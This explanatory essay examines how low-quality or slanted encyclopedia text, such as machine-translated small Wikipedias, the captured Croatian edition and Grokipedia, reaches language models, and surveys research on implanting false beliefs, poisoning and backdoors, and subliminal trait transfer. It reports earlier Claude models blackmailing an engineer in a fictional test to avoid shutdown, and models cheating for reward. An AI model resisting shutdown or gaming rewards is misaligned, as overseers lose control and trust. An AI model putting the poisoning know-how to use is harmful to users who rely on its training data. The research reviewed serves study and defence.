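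Later that month, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Wikipedias in other languages had the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are informed guesses rather than counts, but few other people could estimate them.

Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted contributors who were paid to translate articles into other languages with AI, after finding that the translations had added errors. Somebody had to compare the translations with the originals to find those errors, and the smallest editions can't count on having anyone to do that.

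Machine-written text in a small language can be acceptable if a competent speaker reads all of it. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project in which a GPT model produced summaries in Welsh and a person proofread each one. The proofreader found very few factual errors and nothing invented. Most corrections were to the Welsh itself, such as where "silent films" had been translated as "Ffilmau tawel" (quiet films). Some mistakes recurred across the whole set, so the proofreader could correct them in bulk, as Ramsey could have done by rerunning Rambot.

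### From small editions into models

Developers of multilingual models have often trained them on whole Wikipedias, as Google did in 2018 for multilingual BERT, an influential early language model. A model card on Hugging Face describes a version trained on the 102 languages with the largest Wikipedias. Because languages were chosen by the size of their Wikipedias, a bot could get a language onto the list by adding enough articles. Google's list included Cebuano, Waray and Volapük. It also included Scots, two years before the Reddit post.

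Translation models learn from pairs of matching sentences, which developers also collect from Wikipedia. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) describes WikiMatrix, a collection of 135 million sentence pairs in 85 languages. Its makers split Wikipedia pages into sentences, matched them across languages automatically, and trained translation models on the pairs. If one sentence in a pair is a bad machine translation, a model trained on that pair learns to imitate it.

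This could become a loop in which people publish a machine translator's mistakes on Wikipedia and developers train the next translator on them. There is good evidence for each step, but nobody seems to have followed a particular mistake through the whole loop or measured how much worse a translator became as a result. *MIT Technology Review*'s headline called it a "doom spiral", which is a reasonable fear but still an inference.

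Audits of the training text also don't show how much of the trouble came from Wikipedia. For *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Google's researchers collected text in 1,503 languages with few resources and audited 72 of them. The median quality score was 80%, and an average of 16% of the text was in the wrong language, but the text came from the web generally.

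*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models had influenced about 1% of Wikipedia's text in certain categories. It also simulates machine-written text entering translation tests based on Wikipedia, and finds that the models' scores could rise and their ranking could change. A developer might then miss the damage because the test contained the same kind of text as the training data.

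### What cleaning removes

Tatariya and colleagues ran the broadest audit of small Wikipedias as training data. They treated every edition except English like raw web text and applied three filters to remove characters from the wrong script, exact copies of articles, and near-copies. Together the filters removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. Near-copies were by far the largest group, making up 80% of the articles in Cebuano, 58% in Vietnamese and 47% in Swedish. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "reference".

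Some of the near-copies held different facts. In the Pangasinan edition, also in a Philippine language, the articles on three regions used the same sentences with different populations and areas. The filter treats them as duplicates, but a reader who wanted the population of Central Luzon would need the article on that region. A developer who wants the facts would do better to train on the original table, or to rewrite it in more varied sentences.

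To test whether the removed text mattered, the researchers trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, with and without filtering, and measured how well they sorted texts by topic. Filtering changed most scores by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the Cebuano score from 0.39 to 0.51, but lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose Wikipedia has only about 13,000 articles, from 0.27 to 0.15. The drop suggests that when an edition is very small, removing even repetitive text can hurt a model. But filtering helped when the researchers took a model already trained on other languages and trained it further on Acehnese text.

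Two of the other results are weak evidence. Models trained on random samples of the same size as the filtered text did much worse, but probably not only because the filters chose well. The average also fell from 0.61 to 0.51 for the cleanest editions, where a random sample of that size should contain nearly everything. Models trained on 100 languages at once averaged 0.25 on a reading test with four possible answers, with or without filtering, which is no better than guessing.

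None of these tests measured the models' factual knowledge. The experiments support removing repetitive text from large bot-made editions, but they can't show whether a model learned false statements from the text that remained.

The researchers also sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived the filters. Cebuano was in the bottom tier, as expected, but Scots and Greenlandic were in the top one. Volunteers had spent several years repairing the Scots edition, so its rating may be partly deserved. Greenlandic's rating is much harder to defend, because the Language Committee found most of the articles short or unintelligible. Tatariya and colleagues took high ratings for very small languages as a sign of dedicated moderators, but an edition can also pass because its nonsense isn't repetitive, and text drafted freely by a language model would pass for the same reason.

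### The Croatian administrators

The Croatian Wikipedia had plenty of competent speakers and much the same written rules as other editions. But from at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used their powers to promote far-right views, reverting and blocking editors who disagreed. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and described its concentration camp at Jasenovac in misleadingly mild terms.

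Croatian newspapers reported the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students to use other editions. But an editor who removed a false statement needed administrators to apply the sourcing rules fairly, and the administrators supported the statement. They could also block anyone who complained too often. The group lost control only after editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned its most powerful member from all of them in late 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's assessment in 2021.

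*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* compares the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which faced similar pressure but avoided capture. Interviews in the study suggest that the rules failed in the Croatian edition because it was an attractive target, admitted few people to positions of power early on, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures. These causes are plausible but not proven, since the study compares only two editions.

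The signals described as useful in earlier sections would have failed here. Text survived for years because administrators protected it, and reverts could be rare because opponents had been blocked or had left. The filters used by Tatariya and colleagues don't help either. They put Croatian in the top tier and Serbian in the third, because the Serbian edition contained many near-copies. The Croatian text they used dated from after the group's fall, but a filter for repetition would hardly have detected the difference. To detect capture, a developer would have to compare an edition's disputed articles with those in other languages, or ask the people who had been blocked from it.

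### Grokipedia in chatbots' answers

Chatbots can spread text from a reference work they never trained on. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations to Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million to Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Law works for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data and stores millions of prompts and answers from several AI products. DiResta and Robertson repeated the figures in August in *Lawfare*, a publication about law and security, and called Grokipedia's share small but "not trivial".

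The ratio of Wikipedia to Grokipedia citations varies a lot between products. Law found that most citations to Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, while Google's AI Overviews, which rely heavily on the top search results, seldom cited it. Webtree Online reports that Ahrefs, using 13.6 million prompts, earlier counted about 263,000 ChatGPT answers that cited Grokipedia and 2.9 million ChatGPT citations to Wikipedia, a ratio of only 11 to 1.

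Chatbots also cite Grokipedia far more than one would expect from its readership. Law estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many visits as Grokipedia. Relative to those visits, chatbots cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Law's averages per page are less useful because they relied on incomplete page counts from Ahrefs, which had found about 738,000 pages on Grokipedia and 3.7 million on Wikipedia. Grokipedia had launched with 885,000, and the English Wikipedia alone has over seven million articles.

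The March count may already be out of date. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from about 1.16 million in February to under 210,000 in April. Citations can change just as suddenly. Semrush, another marketing company, recorded sharp drops in ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia and Reddit in mid-September of one year. If the chatbots kept citing Grokipedia that spring and summer, they were citing articles that had stopped changing.

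A citation in a chatbot's answer doesn't mean that the cited page was in the model's training data. When a chatbot searches the web, a program fetches pages and gives the model passages from them with the user's question. The model writes its answer from those passages, but its parameters stay the same. The answer shows a link, so the reader can at least see that the claim came from Grokipedia.

Chatbots usually give no link for claims the model learned in training. A developer could exclude Grokipedia from training and the chatbot's search tool might still cite it, or the developer could train on millions of its articles and the chatbot might never cite one. Ahrefs' count therefore measures how often chatbots point people to Grokipedia, not how much of it models have learned.

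Links can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Grokipedia copied so much of Wikipedia that an answer citing both may have only one source.

Chatbot answers can later become training data. If a chatbot repeats Grokipedia's claim about a town and someone copies the answer into a blog post without the link, a web crawl can collect the post. A developer who had excluded every page on Grokipedia's website would then still train on the claim, because it appears at the blog's address.

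## What models learn from false or slanted documents

A false claim in training text does harm only if a model learns it. Researchers can't easily trace which page an ordinary model learned a claim from, so they write documents they know to be false, train a model on them, and compare it with a model trained on something else.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many machine-written documents that all treat the same claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models. One false claim in their documents was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They worked in four steps.

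1. They described in detail a world in which the claim is true.
2. They reduced the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each fact, a language model thought up kinds of document that might mention it, planned specific documents of each kind, then wrote and revised them.
4. They trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more pretraining text.

They then tested whether the model believed the claim, meaning only that it behaved consistently with the claim in many situations. The model answered a multiple-choice question about details of the false story, another that offered the true and false versions side by side, and an open question. In the strictest test, it saw full descriptions of both versions and had to work out which was more likely to be true.

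The models treated nearly all the claims as true except the most absurd, and even some of those had an effect. After training on documents describing gravity as weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube to solve a physics problem, but it picked the correct law when given descriptions of both.

Wang and colleagues also tried the technique on true events too recent for the models to know about. The models learned about these events at least about as well from the machine-written documents as from real web pages, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn less from an article because a machine wrote it.

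### Which false claims stick

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs, using 24 false claims and the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model trained on the cake documents to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature affected the answers even when the question didn't mention it.

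The beliefs were also hard to remove. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The model kept most of the claims through both challenges. When the researchers put a claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model often dropped the claim when challenged in the same ways. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

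Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, like the one about gravity, were much more fragile. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training was a good predictor of how well training would implant it. This is a problem for reference works, where most errors are plausible. If an article says a bridge opened in 1907 instead of 1904, the wrong date contradicts nothing else a model has learned.

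Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents and found that consistency and directness helped a lot, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents quoted famous institutions, invented ones or none, though this result doesn't show whether explicit labels marking a text as false or reliable matter. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse on indirect tasks like the oven code. An encyclopedia provides some of that variety, because a false date can appear in an article on a bridge, a biography of its engineer and a list of the county's bridges.

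Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

### When the training text also contains the truth

Real training collections that contain a false claim usually contain the correct version too. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of four small models on statements about 52 general-knowledge facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false.

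| False statements in the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

(The abstract gives the last figure for everything from 50% up, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The models had already learned the correct answers in pretraining, which presumably gave those answers an advantage over false ones. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change, so a test partway through training could miss a flip that was about to happen.

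Each false statement in that experiment repeated the same wrong answer. Errors in a real collection may differ from one another, which can change the answer a model is most likely to give. Suppose 100 documents give a year for the opening of a bridge, and only 40 give the right year, 1904. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 1904 a probability of 40%. If the other 60 documents are spread evenly over 20 wrong years, each wrong year gets 3%, and 1904 is easily the most likely answer. If all 60 give 1907, the model will usually answer 1907.

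Scattered errors therefore do less harm even if training has no tendency to favor the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it has such a tendency. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random. In another, the same false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

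share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

| Errors in the training text | Model with 86 million parameters | Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59% | 55–57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49% | 49–51% |

The larger models trained on a different set of problems. Training modestly favored correct solutions over random errors, but models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no such preference in the main experiment. Correct solutions had no advantage at any model size over errors that followed a consistent false rule. When these consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions three to two, the model preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons, rising to 90% at four to one. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct one still had a share of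 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When half of the paragraphs used the same substitutions throughout, such as "Japan" for "France", the models did not prefer the genuine paragraphs.

An earlier version of the paper reported much larger effects because it compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. The correct solution wins that comparison whenever the errors are split among many forms, as in the bridge example. Krestnikov withdrew three claims for reasons like this, which makes the remaining results more believable. One of those results, from a side experiment, is still unexplained. A consistent rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation did somewhat worse than the correct rule.

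So a uniform error probably does considerably more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Human errors can be uniform too, because people share misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around such misconceptions, showed that models repeat falsehoods that are common in human writing, and that making models larger doesn't solve the problem by itself. A language model's errors can also be scattered, as in the example of the town articles.

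How much a mistake affects a model depends on how many documents repeat it. Ten people who write about the bridge from memory will probably give different wrong years, but ten articles by one language model may well all give the same wrong year, 1907. Using several models would help less than it seems, because different models share many errors, as tests of automated checkers also showed. A developer who has a model rewrite each article several times to get more training text also multiplies any errors in the article.

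### A story that outlasted its number

A model's answers to direct questions about a false claim can be a poor guide to how it uses that claim. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. In direct tests, the models favored the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

The researchers then tested the models with a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. With models trained on the false claim, the program picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, but it picked the right one 3 to 26 points less often. A mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin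 can point to some third city, so checking only for Berlin would miss some of the errors the false claim caused.

Slocum and colleagues saw false claims carry over to other tasks much more readily. The variety of their documents is a likely reason, although the tasks were also very different.

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After a model was trained on 100 passages based on the posts, which made up less than 2% of its training text, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires stated that there had been arrests for arson. The claim appeared in 3 answers after training on corrected posts and in 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts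 that produced the claim did not mention arson.

The models often repeated the story of the arrests but left out the number 183. When the researchers changed the figure to the correct 24 but kept the misleading wording, models still learned to talk about arson arrests. Correcting only the number would therefore have left most of the damage.

A text can be slanted without containing a false statement. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political shift faded as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected a test of gender bias. If Grokipedia's biographies of politicians do lean toward their subjects' own views, a model trained on them could pick up some of that slant even if every sentence passed a fact-check.

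### Deliberate tampering

The false documents discussed so far stood in for honest mistakes, but someone who plants text on purpose can choose what it contains and where it appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. About 250 documents were enough regardless of the model's size, so the share of the text an attacker must control shrinks as the collection grows.

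A backdoor is easier to plant than a false fact in one important way, because no other document contradicts it. Millions of pages about Paris would contradict a false claim about the capital of France. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor therefore does not show that 250 documents can change any given belief. It is more worrying for obscure topics, where a few hundred documents could be most of what a model sees.

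Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024) that a Wikipedia snapshot can include malicious edits that volunteers revert soon afterwards. The age filter described earlier would keep most of these edits out, but it doesn't work for text that no one reviews.

### Traits that no fact-checker can see

Even checking every claim would not catch everything a model can pass on to another. Cloud and colleagues (2025, later published in *Nature*) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same model as the teacher. The student then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and found that number sequences could also transmit a tendency toward harmful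 behavior.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) followed up the work on random numbers with ordinary sentences, which are closer to what an encyclopedia contains. The teacher was asked to faithfully paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model checked the paraphrases for changes of meaning. Training on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins made the student 19 points more likely to choose dolphins than training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles, only 2 or 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

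The effect on dolphins was almost as strong, at 18 points, when the sentences called them vicious bullies. Developers already train on machine-written rewrites of encyclopedia articles, and a check of each rewrite against the original would have passed these sentences.

Replications have found that the effect is real but inconsistent. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found that training one Qwen model only on numbers raised the share of its answers naming Donald Trump from 0.06% to 78%. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Mistral model. Some preferences moved in the opposite direction.

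Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the most important objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest with an intermediate number of additional parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. Pretraining adjusts all the parameters, so on this evidence it should be fairly safe from subliminal learning. The objection may not apply to Gisler and colleagues' results, because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

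A second limit is that a trait usually passes only when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. A model in pretraining starts from random parameters, so it shares no starting point with the model that wrote its articles. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary prose did carry a trait between different model designs. In its own experiments, a trait faded only slowly as each student became the next teacher.

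A model may also pass on its traits through the scores it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models saw only a teacher model's ratings of their own attempts, never its text, and still picked up the teacher's trait in 17 of 48 setups. This matters for developers who use one model to rate the text or answers that another learns from.

### Documents that change conduct

Descriptions of how AI systems behave can also affect how a model behaves. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this by training a model on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%,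 although the stories were not about blackmail.

The reasons the text gave mattered more than the actions it showed. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very like the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values reduced it to about 3%. A set in which the AI advised people on their own ethical problems did as well as the largest set of test-like examples, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

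Anthropic found that training on documents about how often Claude cheats to get a high reward could make a model cheat more or less often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first trained on different documents.

These teams wrote millions of tokens for their experiments, whereas an encyclopedia has only a few articles about AI systems, so a handful of critical ones is unlikely to corrupt the next chatbot. But machine-written encyclopedias can grow very fast, and a model that writes thousands of pages about AI in the same tone would come closer to the conditions of the experiments. The stories in those experiments were openly fictional, so their effect did not depend on their being true.

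### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a finished model on a small, concentrated set of text, which is very different from training on one bad article among billions of pages. If the article on the bridge has 1,000 tokens and a developer trains on it six times, about as often as Soofi S went through the English Wikipedia, the total is 6,000 tokens. That is less than a hundredth of the smallest amount that usually implanted a belief in Slocum and colleagues' tests. One wrong article about a well-known subject will therefore hardly ever overturn what a model learns from other sources.

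Obscure subjects are different because the model may have no prior knowledge to overturn. Slocum and colleagues' figure is for implanting claims in a model that had finished pretraining, often to replace something it already knew. We can't infer from it how many mentions a new model needs to learn a date that only one source gives.

Some developers, including those of Apertus, save encyclopedia text for the last phase of pretraining. This phase is more like fine-tuning because the model is already partly trained and the text is a smaller, carefully chosen set. The fine-tuning results therefore probably apply better to it than to the first phase.

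Krestnikov, and Souly and colleagues, trained models from scratch, so their studies come closest to pretraining. But Krestnikov's main results are about mathematics in models far smaller than commercial ones, and Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which are not beliefs about the world. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would pretrain two large models on the same collection of ordinary documents, add false encyclopedia articles to the training data of one, and vary both how well known the subjects are and how many articles repeat each error.

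## Whether source labels and warnings survive training

Most of the false documents in those experiments looked like ordinary ones. Encyclopedia readers can often use a footnote, a warning banner or the publisher's name to judge how far to believe the text. Developers could keep the footnotes and banners that data cleaning usually removes, or add their own labels, but this would help only if a model can use them during training.

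### Random tags for reliable and unreliable text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn, without being told, which labels mark reliable text. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". They wrote short definitions, each containing a label, one of these strings and a real name. The labels were also random strings, so they initially meant nothing to the model. They then trained the model in two stages.

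1. **Learning what the tags mean.** Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the same people. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers. If the definition made "xyz" Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the other tag never fitted.
2. **Reading new definitions.** The model then trained on definitions of people it had not met in the first stage. These were all correct, and no questions came with them, so the tag was the only clue to how far to trust them.

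When the researchers then asked the model about the new people, it did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. They call this implicit meta-learning because the model had learned from ordinary training which text to learn more from.

They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and new groups of people, so a lucky choice of strings is unlikely to explain the result. They also asked about people who had no definition, to see how many answers the model could guess. They describe the effect as "small but significant". It became noticeable in Pythia models at a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

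The effect appeared only when the real name came last in the definition. When the researchers asked directly who "xyz" was, the gap between the two tags widened, but the model did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen. The researchers can't explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag, although it did best with the reliable tag when they merged the two training stages into one.

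In another version, the tags were right only 95% of the time. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad tag. If a model learned to treat Wikipedia's name as a good tag, it would presumably also learn Wikipedia's remaining errors more readily.

### Web addresses in front of documents

A label can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how much each model had stored about the people in them. One-eighth of the text was useful, meaning that each fact in it appeared at least 100 times during training. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. In some runs, every useful biography began with a special marker.

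| Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, no marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one-twentieth | half |
| 300 | one-third | all |
| 600 | two-thirds | not given |
| 1,000 | about three-quarters | not given |

(All the fractions are relative to a model that met each useful fact 100 times and saw no junk.)

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned to give priority to whatever followed the marker, without any instruction about which text was valuable.

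The junk, however, differed from the useful text only in that its facts rarely recurred. It was not false, so the model had learned to recognize repetition rather than accuracy. A model might likewise give priority to a machine-written encyclopedia that makes the same mistake in many articles.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of each real web page, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 without the domain names. A model trained without them needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score as the model trained with them. Domain names helped at every size tested, from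 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers ran each experiment only once.

Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the label only needs to show which documents belong together. The model still learns what to expect from each group. When the researchers began a prompt with the address of a trivia site, the model scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

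None of this shows that the model gave less weight to claims from bad sites. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The model trained with addresses scored 38.5 and the one trained without them scored 35.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Encyclopedias pose two further problems. The first is that millions of Wikipedia articles share one domain name, so it can't distinguish reviewed articles from undiscovered hoaxes. Full page addresses tell the articles apart, but using them raised the average score by only 0.1. A developer could instead label articles by status, such as "reviewed" or "needs sources", which would give some indication of how well each had been checked. The second problem is that some developers save Wikipedia for the end of pretraining, when Gao and colleagues remove the labels. When they kept the labels to the end, the average score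 on unlabeled test questions fell to 50.3.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) and *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tried labeling each document with a quality score. That is closer to what an encyclopedia needs, but the score was a program's estimate of educational value, so a hoax written like a textbook could score well. Labels can also hurt performance. In tests on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text they were continuing. Longer prompts removed the disadvantage.

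### Naming the document behind an answer

Even if a label affects what a model learns, the model may not retain the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues searched Pythia's internal activity for traces of the tag while the model answered questions, and found none in their standard setup. Without such traces, a model could not give a user the source of something it had learned.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a model to name the source of its answers. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one an identifier made from the surnames in it. They trained TinyLlama, a small open model, on all the documents. They then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and name the source, and tested it on the other half.

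The position of the identifier made a large difference. Putting it once at the beginning or end of a document worked badly, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole and not to any one fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those it named the right document first. It therefore got both right for

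0.888 × 0.473 ≈ 42%

of the questions. Repetition made the training text about 80% longer. A cheaper method gave the identifier once, at the end, and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it. Both methods also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order.

The task was easier than real citation, because each fact appeared in only one document and the program let the model name only documents that existed. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on real text, including Wikipedia. It also found that adding an identifier at the end of each document was not enough. Training the model on the link between facts and identifiers raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points.

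Naming sources would help with corrections, since a developer who found a wrong answer could look up the article it came from. But a model may be able to name a source without taking its reliability into account.

### Warnings that a document is false

The simplest safeguard would be to leave a warning in the text. Slocum and colleagues tried this by starting every document they used to implant false claims with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Some versions listed the false parts, and one called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Longer or more conspicuous warnings didn't help.

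The model could interpret the warnings but did not apply them during training. When the researchers showed it a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, it easily identified the warning.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the same failure in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Other sets were about people and things that don't exist. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as false.

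| Documents about | No warning | Warning before and after | Penman's module, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The 30% figure for the dentist is very uncertain, so it isn't good evidence that warnings make matters worse, but the warnings clearly didn't help much. Penman also cites an experiment by Mayne and colleagues in which a model trained on examples of bad behavior labeled as forbidden picked up the behavior almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without the label.

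Penman suggests that the warning may be too small a part of the text. The words the model has to predict after the warning far outnumber those in it, and they are the same as in a document that presents the claim as true.

This may also explain why random tags worked when plain warnings didn't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model many questions whose answers showed how reliable each tag was, whereas a warning in English has no such evidence behind it. In a side experiment, they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about who somebody was, but not when tested with questions about the person's life.

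Slocum and colleagues did find one wording that worked. They trained the model on conversations in which its instructions gave the false story and told it to pretend the story was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer believed the story. The same instruction was much less effective at the top of an ordinary document, a category that includes encyclopedia articles.

Penman's own remedy changes what the model learns from a document without changing the text. A separate module, called Goggles, edits the change each document would make to the model's parameters. Penman prepared the module by comparing the model in training with a copy that had been told the documents were fictional. The module then worked on documents it had never seen, without measurable harm to the model's other knowledge.

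Preparing the module took 16 high-end chips about 12 hours, and Penman tested it only on LoRA training of this one model. The module also stopped working if later training made smaller adjustments than those it was prepared on. For reference works, the bigger obstacle is that the developer has to know which documents are false, and could then leave most of them out. The module makes more sense for text that a model should know about without believing, such as a collection of famous hoaxes.

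A warning banner is still worth having on the live page. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims and their sources in a prompt, and found that the models preferred claims from the more credible source. A chatbot that looks up an article can therefore make some use of a warning, even if the warning probably wouldn't help a model being trained on the article.

### Correcting a model afterwards

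Corrections often appear in a different document from the error. When a journal retracts a paper, for example, it publishes a notice, but copies of the paper stay in circulation. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 well-known retracted papers, without web search. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. When given the title and abstract, they wrongly labeled only 28 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted, so they seem to answer "not retracted" by default unless they have learned otherwise. Some of the notices may not have been in the training data, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to learn from notices they were trained on.

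A developer who retrains from scratch on a newer snapshot doesn't have to remove the error from an existing model, but the new model can still learn it from mirrors and paraphrases. Correcting a model that has already learned the error is harder.

Knowledge editing tries to change single facts in a trained model. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports how often an edited model gave the old answer to a reworded question. After one update with LoRA, a 4-billion-parameter model did this in 3.6% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the test set. The paper's method reduced this to between 0.03% and 2.2%. After a series of updates, the rates were 17.1% with LoRA and 7.7% with the paper's method.

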